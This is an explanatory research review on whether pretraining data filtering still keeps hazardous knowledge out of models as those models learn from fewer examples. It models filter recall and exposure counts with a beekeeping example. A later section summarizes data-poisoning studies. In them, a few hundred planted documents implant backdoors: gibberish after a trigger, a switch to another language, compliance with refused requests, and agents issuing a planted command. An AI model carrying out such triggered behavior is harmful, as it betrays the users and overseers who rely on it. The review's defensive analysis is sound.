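# Whether pretraining data filtering survives more sample-efficient and better-generalizing models

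## What is pretraining filtering, and why might better learners defeat it?

Pretraining filtering removes text on a chosen subject from the corpus on which a language model is first trained. Developers use it to keep models from learning things that could help someone do serious harm, especially how to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The more common safeguard is to leave that text in and later train the model to refuse certain requests. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, and people have repeatedly extracted it with cleverly worded prompts or a little further training. When a developer publishes a model's weights for download (an "open-weight" model), anyone can do that further training, and nobody can recall the copies. People can extract much less from a model that never learned the material.

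Filtering may work less well on future models. Every filter misses some documents. A model that must see a fact hundreds of times to retain it will probably not learn it from four pages the filter missed, but a model that learns from fewer examples might. A model that reasons better might work out the fact without seeing those pages.

### How a model is pretrained

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Pretraining is the long first phase of setting them, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across massive amounts of web text (Li, 2026, *Systematic Explorations for Data-Efficient LLM Training*). At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures the model's error, and is high when the token that actually came next had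 received a low probability. Researchers average the loss over many tokens. After each batch of text, the training software shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

Language models learn facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. Storing the name of Peru's capital, for example, helps a model predict the end of certain sentences. No one knows precisely which parameters hold the fact, so removing it after training is difficult. Leaving the sentences that contain it out of the training data is easier, at least in principle.

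Pretraining datasets are too large to filter by hand, so the filtering has to be automated. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by commercial standards, on 500 billion tokens from about 410 million documents, and then on another 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected text.

### What a filter does

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method, as carried out at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers used a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, to score every document for harmfulness. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold and pretrained a new model from scratch on the rest.

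O'Brien and colleagues first screened documents with a blocklist, which takes less compute than a classifier. They compiled 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers and kept any document that contained fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed without further inspection. They dropped the rest or, in a milder version, sent them to a classifier.

A filter can also work on smaller units than documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, scored individual tokens, so an article on hydroponic farming that mentions foodborne illness in passing loses only those few words. They either left the marked tokens out of the loss calculation or replaced them with a blank. They filtered out medicine as a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for a dangerous one. The target domain is the knowledge a filter is meant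 to keep out, whether real or proxy, and the retained domain is what the model is supposed to keep. An imprecise filter first damages the part of the retained domain closest to the target, which is biology when the target is medicine.

A filter's recall is the share of target-domain material it catches, and its precision is the share of what it catches that belongs to that domain. Lowering the filter's threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues reached about 98% recall at 44% precision on their broader test set, so more than half of what it flagged was outside the target domain. They deliberately accepted this, and the models lost little general ability.

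### Why every filter misses something

Residual documents are the target-domain documents that the filter misses, and the model trains on them like any others. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why there will always be some. Good labels are expensive at the scale of a web corpus, so developers resort to keywords and small classifiers. Unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents. Many ideas also have both good and bad uses, so there is no clear boundary for a classifier to learn.

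A few stray sentences in the training data can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents. Some of those documents contained scraps of French, such as a quoted phrase, and researchers could later get the model to produce basic French.

Developers also know their recall less well than a figure like 98% suggests. O'Brien and colleagues started from labelled examples that were almost all scientific papers, and they warn that a classifier trained on these may do worse on lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. To widen the range, they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added ordinary web pages. But the blocklist had already flagged all of those web pages, so a test built this way cannot measure how many pages the blocklist missed.

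Chen and colleagues ran into a related problem. Their classifier that was most accurate on test documents written by a language model failed when they added it as a second check on the real corpus. The resulting filter no longer reduced the trained model's harmful knowledge at all. They suspect that real documents differ from the synthetic ones.

### A running example

Suppose a filter is meant to remove beekeeping from a corpus that holds 200,000 documents about it, and the model reads each document once. A filter with 98% recall would leave 4,000 of those documents in the corpus, while one with 99.9% recall would leave 200.

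What matters for any single fact is its number of exposures, meaning the encounters with that fact during training, in whatever wording. Take a fact that 200 of the beekeeping documents state once each. If the filter's misses are independent of one another, the expected number of surviving statements is

$$200 \times (1 - 0.98) = 4.$$

At 99.9% recall, the expected number of surviving statements is 0.2. The chance that at least one survives is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%, compared with 98% for the weaker filter. So even the stricter filter fails to fully remove nearly one in five such facts, though what remains is usually a single sentence that appears once in training.

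It is generous to assume that a filter misses each document independently, because documents that share the reason for being missed get through together. Exact copies of a page receive the same score, and almost all of a forum where hobbyists avoid technical vocabulary may get past a keyword list.

Suppose 190,000 of the beekeeping documents are articles and 10,000 are forum threads, and the filter catches 99.9% of the articles but only 62% of the threads. Overall recall is still 98%. But a fact stated in 200 articles now survives in 0.2 of them on average, while a fact stated in 200 threads survives in about 76, nearly 400 times as many. The overall recall figure doesn't show this difference, which favors the survival of informal, practical facts that people discuss in threads and seldom publish.

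### Four things that "better" can mean

Whether four exposures are harmless depends on the learner. People who talk about "better models" often conflate four properties that affect filtering in different ways.

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) measured it for facts by counting how often each fact occurs in a corpus and then questioning several models trained on that corpus. Most of the models did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on rare ones. Filtering makes its target facts rare, so general statistics such as average loss are a poor guide to how well a filter works. For example, according to *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), training with very coarse, four-bit arithmetic slows the learning of rare facts, and this slowdown may not show in the loss curve.

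Memory capacity is how much a model can hold, however often it sees the material. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured it by training models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. They found a capacity of roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a lower figure for its own models, about 0.8 bits per parameter, but capacity again grew almost linearly with the number of parameters.

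At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of storage per token. Facts therefore compete for space, and a larger model may retain a rare fact that a smaller one loses, even if it learns the fact no faster. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) distinguishes the effect of capacity from that of learning speed by mixing artificial tasks into the training text. On the more frequent tasks, greater size only made learning faster. When a task appeared just once per batch, the smaller models eventually stopped improving, while the larger ones continued to improve.

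A model generalizes when it performs well on things its training data don't state directly. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers what 2 to the power of 100 is. It may have memorized the number or done the multiplication. Removing every page that contains the number from the training data would prevent the model from memorizing it, but not from calculating it.

Overall capability, which benchmarks measure and users notice, can rise through any of these properties, but also through more data, cleaner data or more time to reason before answering. The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a result which, read naively, implies that better data produced most of the gains from 2019 to 2024, though it cautions against dismissing improvements in the models themselves. Higher scores alone are therefore weak evidence that a model needs fewer exposures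 to learn a fact.

### Four routes around a filter

A filtered model can still come by the target knowledge in four ways:

1. It learns the knowledge from residual documents.
2. It learns it in another language or format and carries it over.
3. It infers it from permitted science.
4. It receives it at the time of use.

Of the ways a model could get around filtering, learning from residual documents, those that remain after filtering, depends most directly on sample efficiency. A model can learn a fact this way only if the fact appears in those documents, appears often enough to be learned, and the model has the capacity to retain it. Shilov and colleagues fear that, as larger models become more sample-efficient, even small amounts of mislabelled text could give rise to dangerous capabilities. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, an older forum post, draws the opposite conclusion,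 that a filter with a moderately low miss rate should suffice because sample efficiency is currently very low. The two disagree about how much missed text is enough for a model to learn from, and that amount changes as models improve.

Shilov and colleagues tried to keep Spanish out of a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and the filter's protection fell quickly once even a little Spanish got past it. But a language is a broad skill, and every Spanish story that gets through gives the model practice in all of it. A single isolated fact could require many more exposures. Text that gets past a filter also doesn't have to be coherent to be useful. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that sufficiently large models gained something even from documents whose words had been shuffled.

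A model can carry over filtered knowledge from another language or format only if the filter is weaker there, as an English keyword list is on Arabic text, and the model can use what it learned in one form when working in the other. Researchers can test the second condition separately. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) insert made-up facts into the training text a known number of times in each language and calculate how much an exposure in one language helps the model answer questions in the other.

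A model can infer a filtered fact from permitted science only if the fact follows from what remains in the training data and the model is able to draw the conclusion. In beekeeping, for example, someone who knows insect physiology and some physics could work out why bees crowd together in winter, but not the year in which a certain county's beekeepers founded their association. When a fact does follow from the remaining data, the filter's recall stops mattering, because even a perfect filter would leave the premises in place.

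A model can use knowledge it never learned in pretraining if a user pastes in a document or a search tool fetches one. EleutherAI's plain-language companion to the paper, *Deep Ignorance*, describes a test of this. On questions drawn from scientific abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but came near the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. An abstract that contains the answer is an easy case. In general, someone has to be able to get the text, and the model needs enough background to understand it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that human experts are better than laypeople at searching the web for answers in their field. The same may be true of models, but the researchers knew of no direct test in large ones.

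### The open problem

Casper and colleagues write that it is unclear whether larger and more sample-efficient models need increasingly extensive filtering, and they list this central question among the field's unsolved problems. They separately ask whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that a filter has approved. Progress on both questions is slow because developers may not discover that a filter is bad until the end of a long training run, and they may then have to start again.

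Greater efficiency can also help the filter. Rathi and Radford observe that a sufficiently large model can learn the retained domain from whatever text an aggressive filter leaves, so a developer could lower the threshold and discard more innocent documents to improve recall. In the beekeeping example, this would reduce the residual documents from 4,000 towards 200. Their experiments show filtering working at present model sizes, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from a few samples the filter missed, or from a few examples that a search tool retrieves.

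## How many times must a model see a fact to learn it?

In the beekeeping example, a filter with 98% recall leaves about four of the 200 documents that state a fact. Experiments on language models suggest that four exposures are usually too few, but their estimates of how many are enough vary widely. In some experiments a model has learned most facts after a few hundred exposures, while in others it has learned almost none after 3,000. The results differ partly because the experiments use different criteria for having learned a fact.

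Suppose a page that remains after filtering says that smoke calms bees by masking their alarm scent. A model might learn only to finish the sentence from its opening words. It might also learn to answer a differently worded question, such as why beekeepers carry smokers. Or it might learn to use the fact, for example by advising someone who has just been stung to smoke the spot before carrying on. Developers who filter hazardous subjects worry mostly about this last ability, which is the slowest of the three to develop.

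### Reciting, answering and using

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested all three in the same models. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, so that the models could not learn the facts from their ordinary training data. They then resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a family of open models with public intermediate versions, and mixed the passages into the usual text. Each passage came with 15 unfinished sentences: five copied from it, five reworded, and five that could be finished only by combining several of its statements. The researchers tracked the probability the model gave to the correct endings.

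In the experiment, some passages appeared once, some ten times in the same words and some ten times in new words, with 100 training steps between appearances. Each appearance immediately raised the probability the model gave to the test sentences. The rise was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for reworded ones and smallest for those that combined several of its statements. When the passage's wording changed each time, the gap between copied and reworded sentences almost disappeared. Ten exposures are too few to show how many the model would need to learn each kind of sentence fully.

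Variety seems to matter more than repetition for teaching a model to use a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of teaching facts to already trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. One group of models saw the same sentence repeatedly, while the other saw restatements, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The models that saw only repetition often gave roughly the right answer but not the exact one, and scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. Under strict marking, they also did worse than the other group on questions that required applying a fact or combining it with another. Gaber and colleagues cite earlier work in which about five different phrasings of a fact were enough for the knowledge to generalize. Four documents left after filtering, each by a different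 author, would therefore probably teach a model more than four copies of one page.

### Forgetting between exposures

The gains that Chang and colleagues measured did not last. Once a passage stopped appearing, the probabilities drifted back down. The share of the gain that remained, $R$, fell in proportion to the logarithm of the training time $t$ since the last exposure:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

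For the 7-billion-parameter model, $a$ was between 0.14 and 0.26, so each tenfold increase in elapsed training removed another 14 to 26% of the original gain.

If that line continues, the gain eventually reaches zero. For the 7-billion-parameter model midway through pretraining, this would take roughly 90 to 760 billion tokens, depending on the wording and the test. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it would take 13 to 52 billion. Chang and colleagues infer that if a fact's appearances are further apart than this, the gains from them can never accumulate, however long training lasts. They measured forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens, so this is a long extrapolation, and they expect the real limit to vary from fact to fact.

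The limit also depends on batch size, the amount of text used for each parameter update. When the researchers cut the batch size to one-sixteenth, each exposure to a fact had a larger immediate effect, but the projected time until the model completely forgot the fact fell by a factor of dozens. Large batches, which are standard in pretraining, help a model retain rare facts.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* offers an explanation of why size also helps. Its experiments kept a rare task's overall frequency fixed and varied only the gap between appearances. Longer gaps made learning worse. Small models learned a little from each appearance but lost it before the next, because updates from common text kept overwriting it. A large model already predicts common text well, so those updates are weak, and it can build on what it retained from the previous appearance.

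### Exposure curves for invented facts

To count exactly how many times a model sees a fact, researchers have to invent the fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models only on short biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each biography gave six details, such as a birth date and an employer. In the main version, software chose new sentence patterns and a new order for the details each time a biography appeared. Because the details were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits a model needed to reproduce them. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits.

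Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. Even at the lower rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold over 400 million birth dates. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that at the higher rate it could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

But these models were trained only on useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven junk tokens for every useful one, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they had without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, models trained with junk stored slightly less than models trained without it had stored after 100. Residual documents make up far less than one-eighth of the training data, so the bits-per-parameter figures are of little use for predicting whether a model will learn one of them.

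However, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 when every useful text in the experiment began with a marker, much as each page of a website might begin with the site's name. The models learned without being told which marker indicated useful text. If most of the residual documents come from one beekeeping forum and carry its name, a model may learn them more readily than the same number of scattered pages.

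Gaber and colleagues ran an experiment closer to real pretraining. They invented 2,048 facts, for example that a spice called Arqous comes from celery stalks. For each fact, they had a language model write 200 to 300 short texts per language stating it, such as blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. They scattered these through ordinary web text while training a model with 360 million parameters, and then asked that model multiple-choice questions that had never appeared in training. Accuracy was 34% for facts the model had never seen. It climbed steeply up to about 300 exposures and flattened near 1,000, at 96%. The rise was roughly logarithmic, so early exposures added much more than later ones.

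Four-option questions are an easy test, because a faint association is enough to pick the right answer. When Gaber and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented people who had common names, accuracy started at 60% with no exposures. They suspect that the model could work out answers from facts about real people or from poorly written questions.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also found diminishing returns in a larger model, but at a much lower level. It reports further training of Qwen3-8B, a finished model with 8 billion parameters, on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model's rate of belief was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500. False facts may have to overcome what a model already knows, which a filtered fact would not. But the new documents came in a short burst, with little time for forgetting.

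### Why ordinary text gives higher counts

Facts in real corpora seem to need more exposures. Christoph and colleagues trained eight models, with 172 to 432 million parameters, on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. Accuracy was 26 to 33% on facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times in the corpus, by their count, and 79 to 89% on more frequent facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found the same dependence on frequency in models with up to 176 billion parameters. It measured frequency by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer.

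Neither study counts how many times a fact is stated. Christoph and colleagues counted every sentence that contained both names, such as "Boeing 747" and "Boeing", though many such sentences don't state who made the aircraft. Gaber and colleagues suggest that this overcounting is one reason learning looks slower in natural text, since a fact with 1,000 recorded occurrences may have been stated only a few hundred times.

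Counts can also be too low, because a text that names the aircraft in one sentence and "the company" in the next states the fact without being counted. This may help explain a result in *Rewriting History* (2025), which added and removed documents related to particular facts and then checked what models learned. Adding documents generally helped and removing them generally hurt, but models sometimes failed to learn a fact after documents were added, or still learned it after documents were removed.

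Some of the highest counts come from a more demanding test. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for a single simple operation that turns the internal representation of any country into that of its capital, or of any company into that of its chief executive. Such an operation appeared consistently once the pairs in a relation had occurred together in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B, regardless of how early in training the model reached that count. These counts indicate when a model represents a whole class of facts in a consistent way, and it can answer questions about many of those facts well before then.

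### Do larger models need fewer exposures?

Early work on this question studied recitation of training text. Chang and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that larger models memorize more of that text, and Tirumala and colleagues, who studied how models memorize and forget it. Later studies extend the finding about size to facts. In Chang and colleagues' own experiment with OLMo models, each exposure to a fact had more effect on the model with 7 billion parameters than on the one with 1 billion. More pretraining did not increase the effect of an exposure, which was no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion.

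Christoph and colleagues provide a formula that puts a number on the advantage. They modelled the probability that a model answers correctly about a fact it has met $x$ times as

$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

where a higher $\alpha$ means a more sample-efficient model. For two models of the same design, $\alpha$ was 0.103 at 208 million parameters and 0.120 at 360 million. By this formula, the larger model needs about 52 exposures to do as well as the smaller one does with 100. Merullo and colleagues' thresholds for the two OLMo models point the same way, with a fourfold drop for a sevenfold increase in size, though they decline to draw conclusions from three models.

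Larger models can also store more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts estimates of storage capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, the lowest being Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for facts. On a simple view, a model stores whatever it reads, including rare facts, until it runs out of space.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that the number of times a model sees a fact does not by itself determine whether the model learns it. They mixed invented biographies into web text in varying proportions, trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested whether each model could reproduce the biographical details exactly. In a test with 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from them when they made up 25% or less of the training text. Accuracy began to climb above about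 30%. Longer training did not help below this threshold; at a 20% share, accuracy was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

Their explanation is that facts compete with everything else for a limited store. Training lowers the average loss, so it favors whatever lowers the loss most per bit of storage. For a fact, that benefit is proportional to $f$, how often the fact comes up in the training text. For general patterns of web text, the loss of a model with capacity $M$ follows roughly $C + A M^{-\alpha}$, where $A$, $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants (this $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one above). One more bit spent on those patterns therefore lowers the loss by $\alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The fact earns its place only when its benefit is greater, which gives a threshold frequency of

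$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the web-text loss and measured 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in published models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using Wikipedia article readership as a stand-in for how often facts occur.

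Near the threshold, small changes in the training data have large effects. When the researchers expanded a set of real Wikipedia biographies by 10% with compact restatements, the model learned about four times as many facts, and when they expanded it by 30%, the model learned about 20 times as many. A filter that misses slightly more text could make a similar difference for facts just below a model's threshold.

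One model learned nothing from 3,000 exposures, while Gaber and colleagues' model learned nearly everything from 1,000. The second model was about five times larger, and its facts also appeared much more often in training. Its 1,000 exposures came within 7.2 billion tokens, or about one every 7 million, while the 3,000 exposures were spread over 512 billion tokens, or about one every 170 million. Exposure counts from runs of different lengths are therefore hard to compare without also knowing the frequency.

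The sharp thresholds are also compatible with Gaber and colleagues' smooth curve. Gu and colleagues note that real knowledge varies in difficulty, so different facts may have different thresholds. An average over many such facts would rise gradually even if a model learned each one abruptly. On that reading, a few exposures teach a model the easiest facts rather than a little of every fact.

### What four surviving statements would teach

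Two of the curves come from models with 360 million parameters, and both can be applied to the beekeeping example. For Gaber and colleagues' model, the estimates below use an assumed logarithmic curve that rises from 34% at no exposures to 96% at 1,000. For Christoph and colleagues' model, they use the formula with $\alpha = 0.120$.

| Statements of the fact in training | Case in the beekeeping example | Accuracy, invented facts (Gaber and colleagues) | Accuracy, Wikipedia facts (Christoph and colleagues) |
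|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A perfect filter | 34% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% recall, independent misses | 48% | 27% |
| 76 | The same recall, fact stated only in forum threads | 73% | 48% |
| 200 | No filter | 82% | 53% |

Both curves suggest that cutting 200 statements to four removes roughly two-thirds of what the model would have gained from them. That is real protection, but the model still learns something from the remaining four. If the filter misses most statements of a fact because they appear in forum threads, the model keeps more than 80% of the gain. These estimates are rough because the logarithmic curve is least certain at very low counts, and the Wikipedia formula predicts much lower accuracy on the most frequent facts than was measured. Both tests also let the model choose among supplied answers, which is easier than using a fact.

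Both models had short training runs. Four exposures spread evenly over 7.2 billion tokens are less than 2 billion tokens apart. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens. In a run of that length, the exposures would be about 140 billion tokens apart, which is within the range where Chang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model would have lost its gain completely. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, they would be nearly 4 trillion apart, and the gain from each would be gone long before the next. Reading the corpus more than once would add exposures. A document that happens to come near the end of training would also help, because it leaves little time for forgetting. The chance that at least one of four randomly placed documents falls in the last 100 billion tokens is 55% in the 550-billion-token run and about 3% in the 15-trillion-token run.

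Larger models weaken competition for storage more than they weaken the other protection. The 70-million-parameter model in Gu and colleagues' experiment began to learn biographies when each appeared about once per 107 million tokens. If their measured exponent held far beyond the sizes they tested, a fact that appears four times in 550 billion tokens would meet the threshold in a model with about 35 billion parameters. A fact that appears four times in 15 trillion tokens would require a model with about 600 billion. Developers already train models of both sizes, so competition for storage may not keep such a fact out of them. But the threshold applies to models that have trained long enough to settle, and meeting it only means that the fact is worth storing. Four brief exposures may still be too few for the model to store it.

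There is little evidence on that last point above about 8 billion parameters, the largest size in the controlled experiments described here. Even the rarest task in *Why Larger Models Learn More* appeared about once every ten batches, or roughly 5,000 times in a full run, and the researchers say they did not test extreme frequencies or larger models. The 2022 study of models with up to 176 billion parameters estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions well about facts that rarely appear in the training data. That estimate favors the filter if only model size changes.

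A change in sample efficiency itself would have a more direct effect. In Christoph and colleagues' formula, doubling $\alpha$ squares the term $1 + x$, so four exposures would be worth as much as 24 are to the present model. With the same filter and the same four documents, the model's accuracy on the fact would rise from 27% to 40%.

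## If a fixed number of documents can implant a behavior, must filters keep improving?

Larger models usually train on larger corpora, so a filter with the same recall lets more target documents through. If what a model learns depends on the proportion of target documents in its training text, the filter still protects equally well, because the rest of the corpus grows too. But if it depends on the number of target documents, the filter must catch a larger share of them as corpora grow to give the same protection.

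The best evidence that a fixed number of documents can implant a behavior comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behavior. The planted behavior is often a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Like poisoned documents, residual documents are a few pages among millions, though nobody plants them on purpose.

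### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Half of the runs were compute-optimal, with about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each corpus that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

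The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Halving or doubling the amount of ordinary training text for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

The same pattern held for other behaviors. In one experiment, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. Planted text made up between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, but success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. In another experiment, researchers taught an already trained model to comply, after a trigger, with requests it would otherwise refuse. Mixing in a hundred times more ordinary examples had almost no effect on whether this worked.

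Packing many planted examples into one batch made them less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior. Documents that a filter misses are usually scattered through the corpus, so nearly every one would contribute to a separate update.

A constant number is surprising, because more ordinary text should dilute the planted documents. The number probably stays constant because larger models learn more from each example, which roughly cancels the dilution in compute-optimal training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) isolated the effect of size by giving every model the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The models were then trained further, on clean data, to act as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. With the more effective of two triggers,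 the agents issued a planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

Those figures are for documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose. When the documents showed examples of the behavior instead, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on only 3.2% of prompts. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a stated rule as a fact about the world, which later training does not correct. This matters for filtering because most of the documents that filters miss also state things in prose.

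However, 250 documents would probably not have been enough here. The poisoned 0.1% amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. With the weaker trigger, cutting the number to 2,500 reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's rate from 20.0% to 1.4% in single runs. Implanting a behavior that survives long further training seems to take far more documents than implanting gibberish output. The researchers still conclude that filters against such attacks need near-perfect recall.

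### From a number of documents to a required recall

Shilov and colleagues apply the constant number to filtering in general. They infer that larger models demand increasingly accurate classifiers to keep the same level of protection. Suppose a corpus contains $H$ target documents and a developer can tolerate at most $N$ misses. The filter then needs

$$\text{recall} \geq 1 - \frac{N}{H}.$$

With $N = 250$ and the 200,000 beekeeping documents of the running example, the filter needs 99.875% recall, so it can miss one document in 800. If the corpus grows until it holds 2,000,000 beekeeping documents, the filter needs 99.9875% recall and can miss only one in 8,000. A filter that stayed at 98% recall would miss 4,000 documents in the smaller corpus and 40,000 in the larger one.

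These figures are slightly too low. Since 250 documents were enough to implant a behavior, the tolerable number must be below 250. If it is 100, the two requirements become 99.95% and 99.995%.

However, $H$ doesn't always grow with the corpus. Adding code or mathematics brings in few pages about beekeeping, and people have written only a limited number of such pages. The formula is most worrying when a developer gathers more of the same kind of web text.

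### How a backdoor differs from a subject

All 250 planted documents teach the same thing, whereas a random selection of 250 missed beekeeping documents might cover swarming, mites, hive design and the law on labelling honey, with only a few pages on each. The relevant count is then how often each fact is stated, and the formula gives odd results when applied to individual facts. A fact stated in only 200 documents would seem to need no filter, because it could never reach 250 exposures, yet the exposure curves for facts suggest that a model learns a good deal from 200 statements.

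The number of documents needed to teach a subject also grows with the number of facts in it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used 100 documents for each false fact when it varied the number of facts, so 100 facts required 10,000 documents and 10,000 facts required a million. If a filter missed 250 documents that each contained one fact, and they were spread evenly over 100 facts, a model would see each fact two or three times.

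A trigger is also unusually easy to learn because it appears nowhere in the corpus outside the poisoned documents, so no other text pairs it with a different continuation. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that a network that learns its own features can pick up a trigger from a much smaller share of poisoned examples than a network with fixed features can. By contrast, a page about bees uses words that occur all over the corpus, and other pages may contradict it. For instance, a page may explain that smoke masks bees' alarm scent, while others repeat the old belief that it makes them drowsy.

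But related knowledge can also make a missed page more useful. A filter for beekeeping leaves insect biology in the corpus, and a model that already understands how insects use scent needs to learn less from the page about smoke. Related knowledge doesn't make it easier to learn to produce gibberish after a trigger. The comparison with backdoors could therefore mislead in either direction, but it is more likely to overstate what a few hundred missed documents can teach, because a technical subject contains so much information.

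### Does a constant number hold for facts?

Gu and colleagues trained models on invented biographies and found a frequency below which a model learns almost no facts. This suggests that the number of documents needed is constant only under some conditions. They measured how long a 70-million-parameter model had to train to learn the biographies as they became a smaller share of its text. As the share fell from 80% to 40%, training time rose in inverse proportion, so the model needed about the same number of exposures each time, just as with a backdoor.

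Below a 40% share, the number of exposures the model needed began to rise. At 25%, training took more than twice as long as even an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted. The researchers found a similar threshold when they replaced the biographies with a small skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points.

These experiments kept the model's size fixed while the share fell. In compute-optimal training, the model and the corpus grow together, and Gu and colleagues' own results then point back towards a constant number. By their measurements, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Its corpus is only ten times larger, so a fixed number of statements becomes only ten times rarer. The number of statements required would be

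$$\frac{10}{14} \approx 0.7$$

times what it was before. On this estimate, the number of exposures needed to learn a fact would not merely stay constant as models grow but fall by about 30% for each tenfold increase in size. The estimate assumes that the trend continues at larger sizes and that each model trains long enough to settle, which a compute-optimal run may not allow.

Many developers train well past the compute-optimal point. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 90 times the compute-optimal amount. In such a run, the ordinary text grows much faster than the model's ability to learn from rare examples, so a fixed number of documents should teach it less. Souly and colleagues tested this only narrowly in full pretraining runs, where their largest corpus for a given model size was four times their smallest.

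### An experiment that would settle the matter

Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors require more data. To test whether their result carries over to filtering, researchers could invent a harmless craft with several hundred facts and procedures, some of which depend on others. They would write varied documents about it and mix a fixed number of them into compute-optimal corpora for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For each model size, they would find the smallest number of documents that lets the model answer reworded questions and solve new problems in the craft.

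They would then repeat the experiment with a larger craft to see how the number rises with the amount of knowledge. They would also repeat it with corpora many times the compute-optimal size. Every corpus should include ordinary text on neighboring subjects, since real filtering would leave that text in.

The results would show how fast filters must improve. Let $D$ be the size of the corpus, and suppose that $H$ grows in proportion to it while the tolerable number of misses $N$ grows as $D^{\beta}$. The share of target documents that a filter may miss then changes as

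$$\frac{N}{H} \propto D^{\beta - 1}.$$

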